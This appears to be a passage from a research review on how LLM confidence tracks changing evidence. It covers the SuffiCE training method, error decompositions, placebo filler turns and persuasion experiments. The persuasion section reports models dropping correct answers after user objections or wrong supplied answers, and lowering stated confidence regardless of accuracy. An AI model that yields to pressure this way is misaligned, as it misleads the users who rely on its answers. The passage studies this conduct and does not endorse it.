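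Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, did label sufficiency stage by stage. They studied search agents, which look for documents over several turns before answering. Three experts annotated 190 search records, and GPT-4.1-mini then labelled 28,493 more. Every turn gets one point if the evidence is clear and one if it is sufficient, for a total $E$ of 0, 1 or 2. The ideal agent answers if and only if $E$ is 2. For each record, the calibration error is

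$$\text{CE} = \sum_{k=0}^{2} P(E=k)\,\bigl|P(\text{answer}\mid E=k) - \pi^*(k)\bigr|,$$

where $\pi^*(k)$ is 1 for $k=2$ and 0 otherwise, and the probabilities are shares of the record's turns. The final error averages this over all records.

The metric scores the decision to answer, so the agent never states a confidence. An agent that was 51% sure of its evidence and one that was 99% sure would get the same score if both answered. The metric also penalises an agent for answering from incomplete evidence, even when the answer is almost certainly right.

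Agents trained by reinforcement learning answered without ever finding good evidence in 35% of records, compared with 63% for the untrained model. Their error was only slightly lower, at 0.309 against 0.329, partly because they more often failed to answer after finding good evidence. When they answered with good evidence, they were right 32% of the time, compared with 8% when they had none. A sufficiency label alone would not reveal that most answers based on good evidence were wrong. The 8% may be too low, because Shao and colleagues removed questions on which an agent got credit for a speculative answer while GPT-4.1-mini justifiably declined to answer.

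No study seems to have reported calibration errors for both sufficiency and correctness at every stage. 20Q and GUESS would be convenient places to start, because the Guesser reports at each turn whether other answers still fit. Those reports could serve as provisional sufficiency labels, once a researcher has checked a sample of them against a list of the cities or objects that fit the clues.

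## Checking that confidence changes as much as the chance of success

To test whether confidence follows the success rate as evidence changes, Li and colleagues measured both for the same problem under many combinations of its evidence. They then trained models to make the two change by more similar amounts.

### One problem in many evidence states

The multi-document questions come from *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021). Li and colleagues chose 280 questions that need three paragraphs. Half are chain questions, in which you need each fact to look for the next. One example is whom the first convert to Southeast Asia's most common religion appointed as arbitrator. According to its paragraphs, the religion is Islam, the convert is Ali and the arbitrator is Abu Musa Ashaari. The other half are branching questions, in which two unrelated facts lead to the last one, as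 in the question about Alaska's party and the Senate.

Each question has seven or eight evidence states, including the question alone, three irrelevant paragraphs, and several sets of one, two or three supporting paragraphs. The researchers add irrelevant paragraphs to the smaller sets so that every state except the question alone has three paragraphs. They shuffle the paragraphs once per question and keep that order in every state. A model therefore cannot tell from the number or position of the paragraphs how many are useful.

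The padding and the instructions can both affect success. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that unhelpful documents lowered accuracy even on questions a model could answer without documents. In *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model told to answer only from the supplied text got 0 of 147 runs right when the text was true but off-topic. With no text and a different instruction, it was right 83.7% of the time. Li and colleagues tell the model to use its own knowledge as well and to guess if unsure, which should make such a drop less likely.

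The medical problems are 200 emergency admissions from MIMIC, a hospital database, and 209 exam cases from MedQA. The model chooses among four abdominal diseases for MIMIC and names the diagnosis without a list of options for MedQA. Every state contains the patient's history plus a different selection of physical examination, imaging and other tests. These states have no padding, so their length and headings reveal which kinds of evidence are present.

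More evidence does not always help a model. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues tested models from the Llama 2 generation on the MIMIC admissions (*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, 2024). The models usually diagnosed best from the history and a single type of test. Reordering the same information changed accuracy by up to 18%. Newer models may handle long records better.

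To estimate the success rate, Li and colleagues sample ten answers from each state and calculate the share that are correct. If the true rate is 0.5, about a third of such estimates will be 0.3 or lower, or 0.7 or higher. The noise matters less in averages over hundreds of states. It adds between 0.003 and 0.008 to the Brier score of a perfect confidence, depending on the data set, and the trained models' scores were more than 13 times as high. (The Brier score here is the mean squared difference between confidence and success rate, not between confidence and a single right-or-wrong result.)

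### Two criteria and the split of squared error

Let $p_{i,s}$ be the true success rate in state $s$ of problem $i$, and $c_{i,s}$ the confidence that the model reports there before answering. Evidence-state calibration consists of two criteria. The calibration criterion is the usual one, with success rates in place of single outcomes:

$$\mathbb{E}[p \mid c = v] = v \quad \text{for every confidence } v \text{ that occurs.}$$

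The evidence-sensitivity criterion compares any two states $s$ and $t$ of the same problem:

$$c_{i,t} - c_{i,s} \approx p_{i,t} - p_{i,s}.$$

A confidence that is always 0.1 too high is perfectly sensitive to evidence but miscalibrated. Li and colleagues split the squared error of a confidence into two parts to show that a confidence can also be calibrated but insensitive to evidence.

Take one problem with $m$ states and write $\epsilon_s = c_s - p_s$ for the error in state $s$. The average squared error equals the square of the average error $\bar\epsilon$ plus the variance of the errors:

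$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_s \epsilon_s^2 = \bar\epsilon^{\,2} + \frac{1}{m}\sum_s(\epsilon_s-\bar\epsilon)^2.$$

The variance of any list of numbers is half the average squared difference over all ordered pairs. Here, the difference between two errors is the change in confidence minus the change in success:

$$\delta_{st} = \epsilon_t - \epsilon_s = (c_t - c_s) - (p_t - p_s).$$

Substituting this gives

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_s (c_s-p_s)^2 = \underbrace{(\bar c - \bar p)^2}_{\text{between problems}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{2m^2}\sum_{s,t}\delta_{st}^2}_{\text{within the problem}}.$$

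The split for a whole test set is the average over problems, weighted by their number of states. The between-problem part is the error in each problem's average confidence. The within-problem part is zero exactly when confidence always changes by as much as the chance of success.

Suppose a problem has success rates of 0.2 before a test result and 0.8 after it, and the model reports 0.5 both times. Average success at confidence 0.5 is 0.5, so the model is calibrated. Its errors are +0.3 and −0.3, so the average squared error is 0.09. The between-problem part is 0 because mean confidence equals mean success. The within-problem part is 0.09 because success rose by 0.6 and confidence did not change: $(0.6^2 + 0.6^2)/(2 \times 2^2) = 0.09$.

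Adding another problem, with success rates of 0.6 and 1, shows how differently calibrated confidences can behave. Call the problems A and B.

| Confidence | Between problems | Within problems | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 in every state, the overall success rate | 0.0225 | 0.065 | 0.0875 |
| 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B, each problem's average | 0 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| 0.4 early and 0.9 late, each stage's average | 0.0225 | 0.0025 | 0.025 |
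| The success rate of each state | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four are perfectly calibrated. The constant 0.65 still has both parts of the error, so calibration alone does not remove even the between-problem part. The stage averages would score 0 on ECE@T and InfoECE but still have an error of 0.025.

Even a confidence that meets both criteria exactly can be wrong. If the chance of success rises from 0.2 to 0.6 in one problem and from 0.4 to 0.8 in another, a model could report 0.3 and then 0.7 in both. The model would be calibrated, and every change would be right, but each confidence would be off by 0.1. The total squared error is therefore a stricter test than the two criteria together.

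Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, studied the same weakness in ordinary classifiers. They use the term "grouping loss" for the spread of true probabilities among cases with equal confidence. For example, a calibrated model might assign a 60% cancer risk to everyone in two equally large groups of patients, when all of the first group have cancer and only 20% of the second do. If confidence is calibrated, its entire squared error relative to the true probability is grouping loss. Researchers can normally find only a lower bound for this loss, because each patient has a single outcome, which doesn't reveal the true probability. With language models, they can estimate that probability by asking the same question from the same evidence as many times as the budget allows.

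### Three measures of change

The Brier score and AUROC compare states from the whole test set, so a model can do well on them just by recognising hard problems. In *Repeated Measures Correlation*, Bakdash and Marusich (2017) use invented data to illustrate how much correlations within and between individuals can differ. For ten people measured five times each, two quantities had a correlation of 0.96 within individuals but only 0.13 between the individuals' averages. Li and colleagues add three measures that focus on particular comparisons.

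The change correlation uses pairs of states from the same problem, ordered from less to more evidence. It is the correlation, over all such pairs, between the change in confidence and the change in the measured success rate $\hat p$:

$$\rho_\Delta = \text{Corr}(c_t - c_s,\; \hat p_t - \hat p_s).$$

The change correlation gives no credit to confidence that rises equally with every addition. But correlations ignore scale and constant shifts, as Bakdash and Marusich explain, so it cannot show whether confidence changes by the right amount. It can also fail to show that confidence moved in the wrong direction. Suppose the chance of success changes by −0.2, 0 and +0.4 in three pairs, and confidence changes by +0.1, +0.2 and +0.4. The correlation is exactly 1, even though confidence rose in the first pair while the chance of success fell.

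The mean absolute error of changes, $\Delta$MAE, is the average of $|(c_t-c_s)-(\hat p_t-\hat p_s)|$ over the same pairs. It is 0.17 in the example, so it does reflect the error. However, confidence that hardly changes scores well when the success rate hardly changes. On MIMIC, the success rate of Kimi K2.6 changed by at most 0.1 in about three quarters of pairs. Verbalized confidence had a slightly lower $\Delta$MAE there than the trained confidence (0.182 against 0.188), but its change correlation was about half as high (0.25 against 0.47).

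Sampling noise affects changes more than levels, because each change combines the noise of two estimates. On MuSiQue, the published noise figure implies that even a perfect confidence could have a $\Delta$MAE of up to about 0.12. The trained models scored between 0.24 and 0.29, so noise may account for a noticeable part of their error. Noise also lowers the change correlation of a perfect confidence below 1. Bakdash and Marusich mention a standard correction for this, which researchers could apply here because they can calculate the noise.

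The within-type correlation, $\rho_\text{within}$, groups states that contain the same kind of evidence, such as all those with only a patient's history. It correlates confidence with success within each group and averages the results. Learning only that biopsies tend to help therefore doesn't improve a model's score. However, a model could score well if its confidence depended only on how hard a problem is and never changed as evidence arrived. The measure is also hard to interpret when success barely varies within a group, as in MuSiQue states where almost no question can be answered.

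Adding 0.2 to every confidence would change none of these three measures, as long as no value exceeded 1. A study therefore still needs the Brier score or a reliability diagram to detect an error in the overall level of confidence.

### Training a confidence on success rates

Kadavath and colleagues had already trained models to estimate, before answering, the probability that they can answer a question, called P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". They used 30 sampled answers per question and did not vary the evidence during training. When they asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) was 18%, and it rose to 78% when they supplied an article on the Idaho hall. They did not measure how much the article raised the model's success rate, so it is unclear whether P(IK) should have risen by 60 percentage points.

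SuffiCE (Sufficiency Confidence Estimation), the method of Li and colleagues, trains on the changing evidence directly. The prompt shows the question and the available evidence and offers two options, A for "answer now" and S for "seek more information". Confidence is the probability the model gives to A as its next token, divided by the total for A and S. The researchers then adjust a small set of added weights to minimise

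$$\mathcal{L} = -\hat p\,\log c - (1-\hat p)\log(1-c).$$

If four of ten sampled answers were right, the target $\hat p$ is 0.4. Noise in the targets does not bias the training, because the loss is linear in $\hat p$ and the average of $\hat p$ over repeated samples is the true rate $p$, so the expected loss is smallest at $c = p$. Li and colleagues also prove that the mean squared error is at most half the amount by which the expected loss exceeds its minimum. Reducing the loss therefore limits both the between-problem and within-problem parts of this error on the states used for training.

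They tested four answering models, Kimi K2.6 and three Qwen models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Each model learned to predict its own success. The table compares the untrained A-or-S confidence with SuffiCE on new problems for the two strongest models, and includes Platt scaling for the Brier score.

| Model and data | Brier: untrained / Platt / SuffiCE | AUROC: untrained / SuffiCE | Change correlation: untrained / SuffiCE |
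|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, MIMIC | 0.219 / 0.124 / 0.105 | 0.69 / 0.84 | 0.32 / 0.47 |
| Kimi K2.6, MedQA | 0.223 / 0.150 / 0.141 | 0.71 / 0.80 | 0.41 / 0.47 |
| Kimi K2.6, MuSiQue | 0.184 / 0.142 / 0.134 | 0.75 / 0.79 | 0.43 / 0.63 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, MIMIC | 0.127 / 0.099 / 0.080 | 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.35 / 0.45 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, MedQA | 0.143 / 0.126 / 0.091 | 0.74 / 0.83 | 0.41 / 0.49 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, MuSiQue | 0.182 / 0.123 / 0.092 | 0.74 / 0.83 | 0.27 / 0.72 |

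Across all 12 combinations of model and data set, SuffiCE reduced the Brier score by 20% to 60% and raised AUROC by up to 0.16. Much of the Brier improvement came from correcting the overall scale, since Platt scaling, which fits only two parameters, achieved about half the improvement or more in 11 of the 12 cases. SuffiCE's Brier score was 5% to 28% lower than Platt scaling's. SuffiCE has a clearer advantage in ranking states and following changes, which rescaling can do little to improve.

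The gains in change correlation were largest on MuSiQue, and smaller and less certain on the medical data. For Kimi K2.6 on MedQA, Platt scaling had a change correlation of 0.44 and SuffiCE 0.47, with a standard deviation of 0.06 over three training runs. The test sets have only 60 problems for MIMIC, 63 for MedQA and 80 for MuSiQue. The runs for each dataset used the same test problems, so the standard deviations leave out the uncertainty from the choice of problems. Resampling whole problems would measure that uncertainty.

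Li and colleagues also restricted a model to answering from the states in which it was most confident. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Share of states answered | MIMIC: untrained / SuffiCE | MedQA: untrained / SuffiCE | MuSiQue: untrained / SuffiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97.2 / 100.0 | 93.7 / 99.1 | 55.2 / 68.9 |
| 30% | 93.4 / 98.5 | 77.8 / 84.2 | 45.3 / 56.2 |
| 50% | 89.9 / 95.5 | 65.4 / 74.0 | 39.4 / 42.6 |

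Better ranking reduced errors at every level, but almost a third of the most confident MuSiQue answers were wrong. The experiment fixes the share of states that are answered, so it does not test whether a threshold such as 0.8 would select answers that are right 80% of the time.

To find out whether the varied evidence mattered, they trained Qwen3.5-9B on complete evidence only, for the same number of steps.

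| Data | Change correlation: untrained | Trained on complete evidence | Trained on all states |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| MedQA | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| MuSiQue | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.67 |

Training on all states worked best each time. But on MedQA and MuSiQue, training only on problems with complete evidence produced more than half of the improvement. Some of what a model learns about hard problems seems to help it recognise missing evidence too.

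### Evidence that looks like progress

The effect of training is clearest on chain questions. With only the first two supporting paragraphs, the untrained model's confidence averaged 0.71 and SuffiCE's averaged 0.16, while the success rate was 0.06. In the arbitrator question, those two paragraphs would identify Islam and Ali but not the man Ali appointed. The untrained model treated each useful paragraph as progress towards an answer, and its confidence was similarly high for all three pairs of supporting paragraphs. SuffiCE's confidence was high only for the two pairs that included the last paragraph.

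Success was high for both of those pairs, so the last paragraph, which contains the answer, may often be enough by itself. The experiment cannot confirm this, because none of its states contains only the last paragraph. SuffiCE may therefore have learned to check for a paragraph that answers the final step rather than for a complete chain. That would still be the right behaviour for predicting success, but it could fail on questions where the last paragraph is useless without the earlier ones.

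Even when the evidence is complete, SuffiCE's confidence varies between questions. One question is when the people who first brought slaves to New York came to the country where *The Lord of the Rings* was filmed. With all three paragraphs, Qwen3.5-9B answered it correctly in three of ten attempts. Confidence was 0.96 without training and 0.34 with SuffiCE. On the Alaska question, where two of ten attempts succeeded, SuffiCE's confidence was 0.19.

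A MedQA case shows both parts of the error. A two-day-old boy is vomiting bile and has a swollen abdomen. The diagnosis is Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. An X-ray suggests an obstruction, but only a biopsy identifies its cause.

| Evidence | Success rate | Untrained confidence | SuffiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History and physical examination | 0.4 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
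| History and X-ray | 0.4 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| All of these | 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Across these five states, untrained confidence has a squared error of 0.255, which splits into 0.151 from the error in its average and 0.104 from failing to follow the changes. SuffiCE's error is 0.022, with 0.007 from the average and 0.015 from failing to follow the changes. Its confidence is still somewhat too high before the biopsy and barely changes after the physical examination or the X-ray. However, the apparent rise in success from 0.2 to 0.4 is only two more correct answers out of ten, so the actual chance of success may have changed little.

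Stated confidence can also fall less than accuracy when evidence conflicts. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 nano on invented cases of either Alzheimer-type decline or depression. The model's confidence generally rose with the strength of the evidence. But when cases with moderate evidence of Alzheimer-type decline also contained conflicting signs, accuracy was 56 points lower than in the clear cases (44% compared with 100%), while mean confidence was only 12 points lower (73% compared with 85%). The sizes of these differences are rough, because each figure comes from only nine trials on three cases, and the clear and conflicting cases involved different patients.

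### Moving to another data set or another answering model

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on one medical data set and tested it on the other without further training. Its average success rate was 0.81 on MIMIC and 0.50 on MedQA.

| Training and test data | Brier: untrained / transferred / trained on test data set | AUROC | Change correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC, then MedQA | 0.268 / 0.189 / 0.107 | 0.75 / 0.78 / 0.82 | 0.37 / 0.40 / 0.63 |
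| MedQA, then MIMIC | 0.124 / 0.167 / 0.098 | 0.69 / 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.25 / 0.32 / 0.39 |

The ability to rank states transferred in part. AUROC improved a little under half as much as it did when the model was trained and tested on the same data set. The overall level of confidence did not transfer. After training on MedQA, the model was underconfident on MIMIC and had a worse Brier score there than before training. After training on MIMIC, it was overconfident on MedQA, though less so than the untrained model. Fitting a Platt curve on a modest sample from the new data set might correct the level, since the ranking is already better, but it would do little for the change correlation, which improved only slightly when the model was trained on MIMIC and tested on MedQA.

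One model can be trained to estimate another's chance of success. The researchers trained Qwen models on Kimi K2.6's success rates without showing them its answers. On all three data sets, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted Kimi's success at least as well, by Brier score, as Kimi did after the same training. The 4-billion-parameter model did much worse. A developer could therefore estimate a closed commercial model's chance of success from its sampled answers alone. The result also suggests that much of the skill is judging from the evidence how hard a problem is, and that self-knowledge adds little. Kadavath and colleagues did find a small effect of self-knowledge. When they compared two models, each model's P(IK) was about 6 points higher on questions that only it could answer than on questions that only the other could.

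Trained confidence is still specific to how the answering model works. Li and colleagues switched off extended reasoning, in which a model writes out a long chain of thought before answering. Turning it on could raise success rates, making the old targets wrong, and may also make success harder to predict. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) predicted success rates on contest mathematics from the internal activations of GPT-OSS-20B before it answered. The rank correlation between predicted and actual success fell from 0.58 at low reasoning effort to 0.40 at high effort. Some of this fall may be because success rates differ less between problems when the model succeeds more often.

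A confidence trained on prepared states also may not stay calibrated in live use, where a system sees some states far more often than others. In the example with success rates of 0.2 and 0.8, a confidence of 0.5 for both states is calibrated only if they are equally common. If the system sees the harder state three times as often, average success at that confidence is 0.35. Predicting each state's success rate exactly would avoid this problem, but no model comes close. Li and colleagues did not test live evidence gathering or use in a clinic, where a system's own requests for tests would determine which states it sees.

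## Turns that add no evidence: filler, pressure and supplied answers

In the guessing games and quizbowl sets, every turn brings a clue, so the evidence grows with the number of turns. A program that ignored the clues and raised its confidence on a fixed schedule could score perfectly on ECE@T, InfoECE and Kendall's tau. To rule this out, a researcher needs a control in which the conversation gets longer but the evidence stays the same.

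Tests that put pressure on a model also need controls. Zhaohan Zhang and colleagues found that ECE@T rose after persuasive messages, but some of those messages also suggested an answer. We therefore cannot tell from the rise alone whether the models reacted to the user's tone or to the suggested answer.

### The placebo test

Caiqi Zhang and colleagues replaced the real clue at a given turn in their fixed transcripts with what they call a placebo, an exchange that reveals nothing. They wrote 30 placebos for the city game, in which the user confirms, for example, that the city has roads or access to toilets. The 26 for Twenty Questions include "Is it what it is?" and "Do triangles have three sides?" They compared confidence before the turn, after the real clue and after the placebo.

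Four models, five confidence signals and two games gave 40 comparisons for clues and 40 for filler. Clues changed mean confidence significantly in 27 comparisons, and filler did so in 18. If filler had no effect, about two of its comparisons would be significant by chance. These counts don't show the size or direction of the changes. The table gives mean confidence on GUESS, in percent.

| Model | P(True): before / after filler / after clue | P(Sufficient): before / after filler / after clue |
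|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.6 / 85.4 / 83.3 | 44.2 / 45.9 / 54.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.2 / 88.1 / 95.2 | 14.3 / 3.0 / 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.7 / 35.9 / 50.0 | 41.4 / 20.0 / 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 52.0 / 66.6 / 81.3 | 65.0 / 53.2 / 52.0 |

The smaller Llama model's P(True) rose by 11.8 points after a filler statement that was true of every city, but by only 9.7 points after a real clue. Without the filler control, the 9.7-point rise would have looked like a response to information. For the larger Qwen model, a clue raised P(True) by 29 points and filler raised it by half as much. On 20Q, however, filler lowered P(True) by 3.9 points on average, so P(True) does not simply increase with the number of turns.

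The larger Qwen model's P(Sufficient) fell by 13 points after a real clue and by almost as much after filler, so the extra turn probably caused the drop, rather than a misreading of the clue. Comparing the clue with filler, instead of with the previous turn, keeps the number of turns equal, which isolates the effect of the information. This assumes that a real clue has the same side effects as filler, which may not hold for every model.

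### Is a fall after filler a good sign?

Caiqi Zhang and colleagues conclude that P(Sufficient) is the most robust of the five signals, partly because it falls after uninformative turns. Their main example is the larger Llama model on GUESS, where filler cut P(Sufficient) from 14.27% to 2.97%.

The fall from 14.27% to 2.97% is also an error, because every earlier clue is still in the prompt and the evidence is as sufficient as it was before the filler. The lower figure may well be closer to the truth, since the Guesser still needed at least one more clue in each of these games. In that case, the first figure was too high and the filler corrected it by accident. A system could not rely on such corrections, because a useless message could equally lower its confidence when the evidence was sufficient.

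Averaging the published changes over the four models and two games shows how much the favourable reading depends on these falls. The last column uses absolute changes, so rises and falls do not cancel. All figures are percentage points.

| Source of confidence | Mean change after a clue | Mean change after filler | Mean size of change after filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized | +2.5 | −1.0 | 2.8 |
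| Verbalized after reasoning | +4.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| Self-consistency | +5.8 | −0.5 | 3.3 |
| P(True) | +7.3 | +0.9 | 6.0 |
| P(Sufficient) | +8.1 | −7.3 | 7.7 |

P(Sufficient) separates clues from filler better than the other signals, by about 15 points. But almost half of that separation comes from its fall after filler, and it was the least stable of the five signals when the evidence stayed the same. Verbalized confidence was among the most stable, but it responded least to real clues.

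### When filler lowers accuracy as well

A fall in confidence could be justified if the filler made the model worse at the task. Caiqi Zhang and colleagues publish only the confidences for this test, so readers cannot check whether accuracy changed. The model also makes a new guess in each condition, so some of the change in confidence may come from a different guess.

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, recorded accuracy as well as confidence. They reasoned that irrelevant evidence $E$ should not change the probability of a hypothesis $H$, so that $P(H \mid E) = P(H)$. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with a passage that belonged to a different question. On school science questions, GPT-3.5's stated confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.71 and its accuracy from 0.67 to 0.53. Average overconfidence was therefore 0.18 with or without the passage. On trivia questions, GPT-4o's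 confidence fell from 0.92 to 0.88, while its accuracy barely changed, from 0.94 to 0.935.

An ideal reasoner would ignore the passage, so neither its accuracy nor its confidence would change. If the passage distracts a model, the model's confidence should fall by as much as its chance of success, as Li and colleagues require. GPT-3.5 roughly met this requirement on average, although it failed to ignore the passage. An invariance test therefore needs accuracy figures for every condition. These figures matter less for P(Sufficient), because a distracted model still has the same evidence.

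Kim and colleagues found that filler passages from a different data set disturbed the models less than passages from the same field. The GUESS fillers are all about the city, while many of the 20Q fillers have nothing to do with the object. This might help explain why P(Sufficient) fell by 11 points on average after filler in GUESS but by only 4 in 20Q.

### The same clues in a single prompt

The summaries that cut Qwen2.5 7B's P(Sufficient) from 63% to 13% on 20Q are a test of the same kind. The language model that wrote them was instructed to keep every key attribute in the clues, and accuracy differed between summaries and dialogues by less than a percentage point on average.

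Caiqi Zhang and colleagues suggest that summarising removes cues in the turn structure that help the model judge whether it has enough evidence. If so, P(Sufficient) depends partly on layout, which contains no information about the secret object. The number of turns cannot fully explain the results, because P(Sufficient) fell both when the researchers added a useless turn and when they removed the turns altogether.

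The test doesn't show which of the two values is right. The evidence in 20Q was sufficient at about 12% of turns according to the Guesser's reports, so the summary may have given the more accurate average. But confidence would rarely reach a threshold of 0.5 chosen on dialogues if a developer later summarised the history to save space.

The other signals changed less consistently. On GUESS, P(True) fell from 81% to 52% for the smaller Llama model, while verbalized confidence rose from 81% to 88% for the larger one. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that a model's stated confidence in the same partial solutions was higher, on average, with added context than without it.

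Caiqi Zhang and colleagues conclude from their InfoECE scores that smaller models need the dialogue format for good calibration, while larger ones can use either dialogue or summaries. This conclusion is doubtful because the two Llama models seem to be swapped in the appendix that contains these scores. With summaries, InfoECE for P(Sufficient) on 20Q rose from 7% to 25% in one Llama model and fell from 40% to 10% in the other, which the appendix lists as the larger model.

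If the labels are swapped, the larger Llama model became worse calibrated and the smaller one better, the opposite of the stated pattern. A simpler explanation for both changes is that summaries lowered P(Sufficient), which reduced the calibration error where P(Sufficient) had been far above accuracy and increased it where P(Sufficient) had been about right.

### Tone and supplied answers

Tran separated the speech act in a user's message, such as asking again, agreeing or objecting, from any answer the user supplied, which could be right or wrong. Persuasion studies usually combine the two. Every conversation began with the same question and first reply, and only the user's second message varied. The table gives results for Qwen2.5 7B on 200 trivia questions, 59.5% of which it initially answered correctly.

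| Second message | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong | Accuracy afterwards | Change in stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again | 0 | 5 | 0.570 | −0.10 |
| Agree | 2 | 8 | 0.565 | −0.10 |
| Object, without an answer | 12 | 71 | 0.300 | −0.16 |
| Object and supply a wrong answer | 0 | 30 | 0.445 | −0.17 |
| Supply a wrong answer only | 1 | 77 | 0.215 | −0.14 |
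| Object and supply the right answer | 65 | 15 | 0.845 | −0.15 |
| Supply the right answer only | 57 | 10 | 0.830 | −0.08 |

Most of the effect came from the supplied answer. Supplying the right answer corrected 57 of the 81 initial errors without an objection and 65 with one. A wrong answer did more damage alone than with an objection. An objection without an answer also made the model abandon many right answers, but it seldom led to a correct one.

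Stated confidence fell after all seven messages, including those that raised accuracy by about 25 points. It fell by 0.10 both when the user agreed and when the user asked again. This model's stated confidence therefore seems to fall whenever the conversation continues, largely regardless of whether the answer has improved.

### Four signals on the same transcripts

Tran measured verbalized confidence, sequence likelihood, P(True) and the output of a probe on these conversations. The probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. Tran trained it to predict whether first-turn answers were right, then left it unchanged. The table gives the average change in each signal.

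| Second message | Verbalized | Likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agree | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Object and supply a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Object and supply the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

Asking again adds no evidence about the answer, and accuracy fell by only 2.5 points, so confidence should have stayed roughly constant. Of the four signals, only P(True) did. The probe's score rose by 0.38 on answers that were wrong and stayed wrong, so Tran interprets it as a sign that the model will keep its answer rather than that the answer is true.

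A stable average can hide large changes in individual cases. When the user supplied the right answer, mean P(True) did not change overall, but it rose by 0.15 where the model corrected an error and fell by 0.41 where it replaced an answer that had been marked right.

After an objection with a wrong answer, ECE also changed differently across signals, falling for verbalized confidence, rising for likelihood and staying almost flat for P(True). A researcher who measured only one signal could report that persuasion improves calibration, harms it or has no effect. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that which signal looks better can depend on how a study compares them, even when the answers are identical.

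Verbalized confidence falls even when messages supply the right answer, which makes it especially clear that the fall is not better calibration. Stated confidence averaged about 0.28 at the first turn and fell by 0.15, to roughly 0.13, while accuracy rose to 0.845. ECE is at least the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so it must have been at least about 0.7. Lowering confidence after every message reduces ECE when users mislead the model but greatly increases it when they supply the right answer.

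P(True) also shifted towards underconfidence, although its ECE stayed flat. Mean P(True) fell by 0.26 while accuracy fell by 0.15, so the average difference between confidence and accuracy moved by 0.11 in that direction.

### How far Tran's results extend

The effect of supplied answers is the most general result. Tran tested open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on several question sets. In every full-size combination of model and question set that Tran retained, supplying the right answer corrected at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing with the model did.

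The pattern in the confidence signals is much less general. Verbalized confidence fell after all four main messages on all six Qwen2.5 7B data sets. No other model family showed this pattern, and in Phi-4 verbalized confidence rose after all four messages. When the user asked again, likelihood also rose in three of four other models, and P(True) stayed within 0.03 of its first value. The probe's score on persistent errors still rose on questions it had not seen in training only for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. The ECE comparison covers one model, one question set and one type of message.

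Most of these analyses were exploratory. Tran had predicted that stated confidence would rise under persuasion, but it fell. The results give good reason for any claim about calibration to specify which confidence signal was measured, but they do not establish how each signal behaves in general.

Evidence on commercial models is thinner. Harshavardhan found that the stated confidence of Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell by 3.2 percentage points over four neutral follow-ups, compared with 0.4 points when the same question was repeated in separate conversations. For GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, confidence changed by less than one point over the follow-ups. The sample was small, and one follow-up was a question about what the model was most and least confident about, which could itself lower its confidence.

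### When a supplied answer counts as evidence

A user's answer can be evidence if the user is likely to know. How much it should change confidence then depends on the user's reliability, which Tran's messages do not specify. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) solved this problem in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* by telling each model how accurate its adviser was. The model first chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then received advice from another model.

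Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.8 in option B, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses A. By Bayes' rule, confidence in B should fall to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63.$$

If the adviser is right only 50% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.8. With two options, such advice carries no information and should change nothing, so it serves as a control that looks exactly like real advice. The experiment included this accuracy level and a condition that replaced the adviser's answer with "xx".

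Kumaran and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted their first answer, compared with advice that agreed with it. Seeing their first answer also affected whether models changed it, although it added no evidence about the city. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13% of cases when its first answer was visible and in 33% when it was hidden. Most conversation transcripts include the model's earlier answers, so this effect could influence any confidence measured after the first turn.

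### Equal evidence, equal confidence

The placebo test, the summaries and the repeated questions all test one requirement. If two prompts $x$ and $x'$ contain the same evidence, confidence in an answer $a$ should be the same:

$$c(x, a) = c(x', a).$$

A violation puts a lower limit on calibration error. Let $q$ be the correct confidence, which is the same for both prompts. By the triangle inequality,

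$$|c(x,a) - q| + |c(x',a) - q| \ge |c(x,a) - c(x',a)|.$$

The two errors therefore add up to at least the difference between the confidences, which a researcher can calculate without knowing the right answer. If the 20Q summaries preserved the clues and the guesses stayed the same, P(Sufficient) for Qwen2.5 7B must have been off by at least 25 points on average in one of the two formats.

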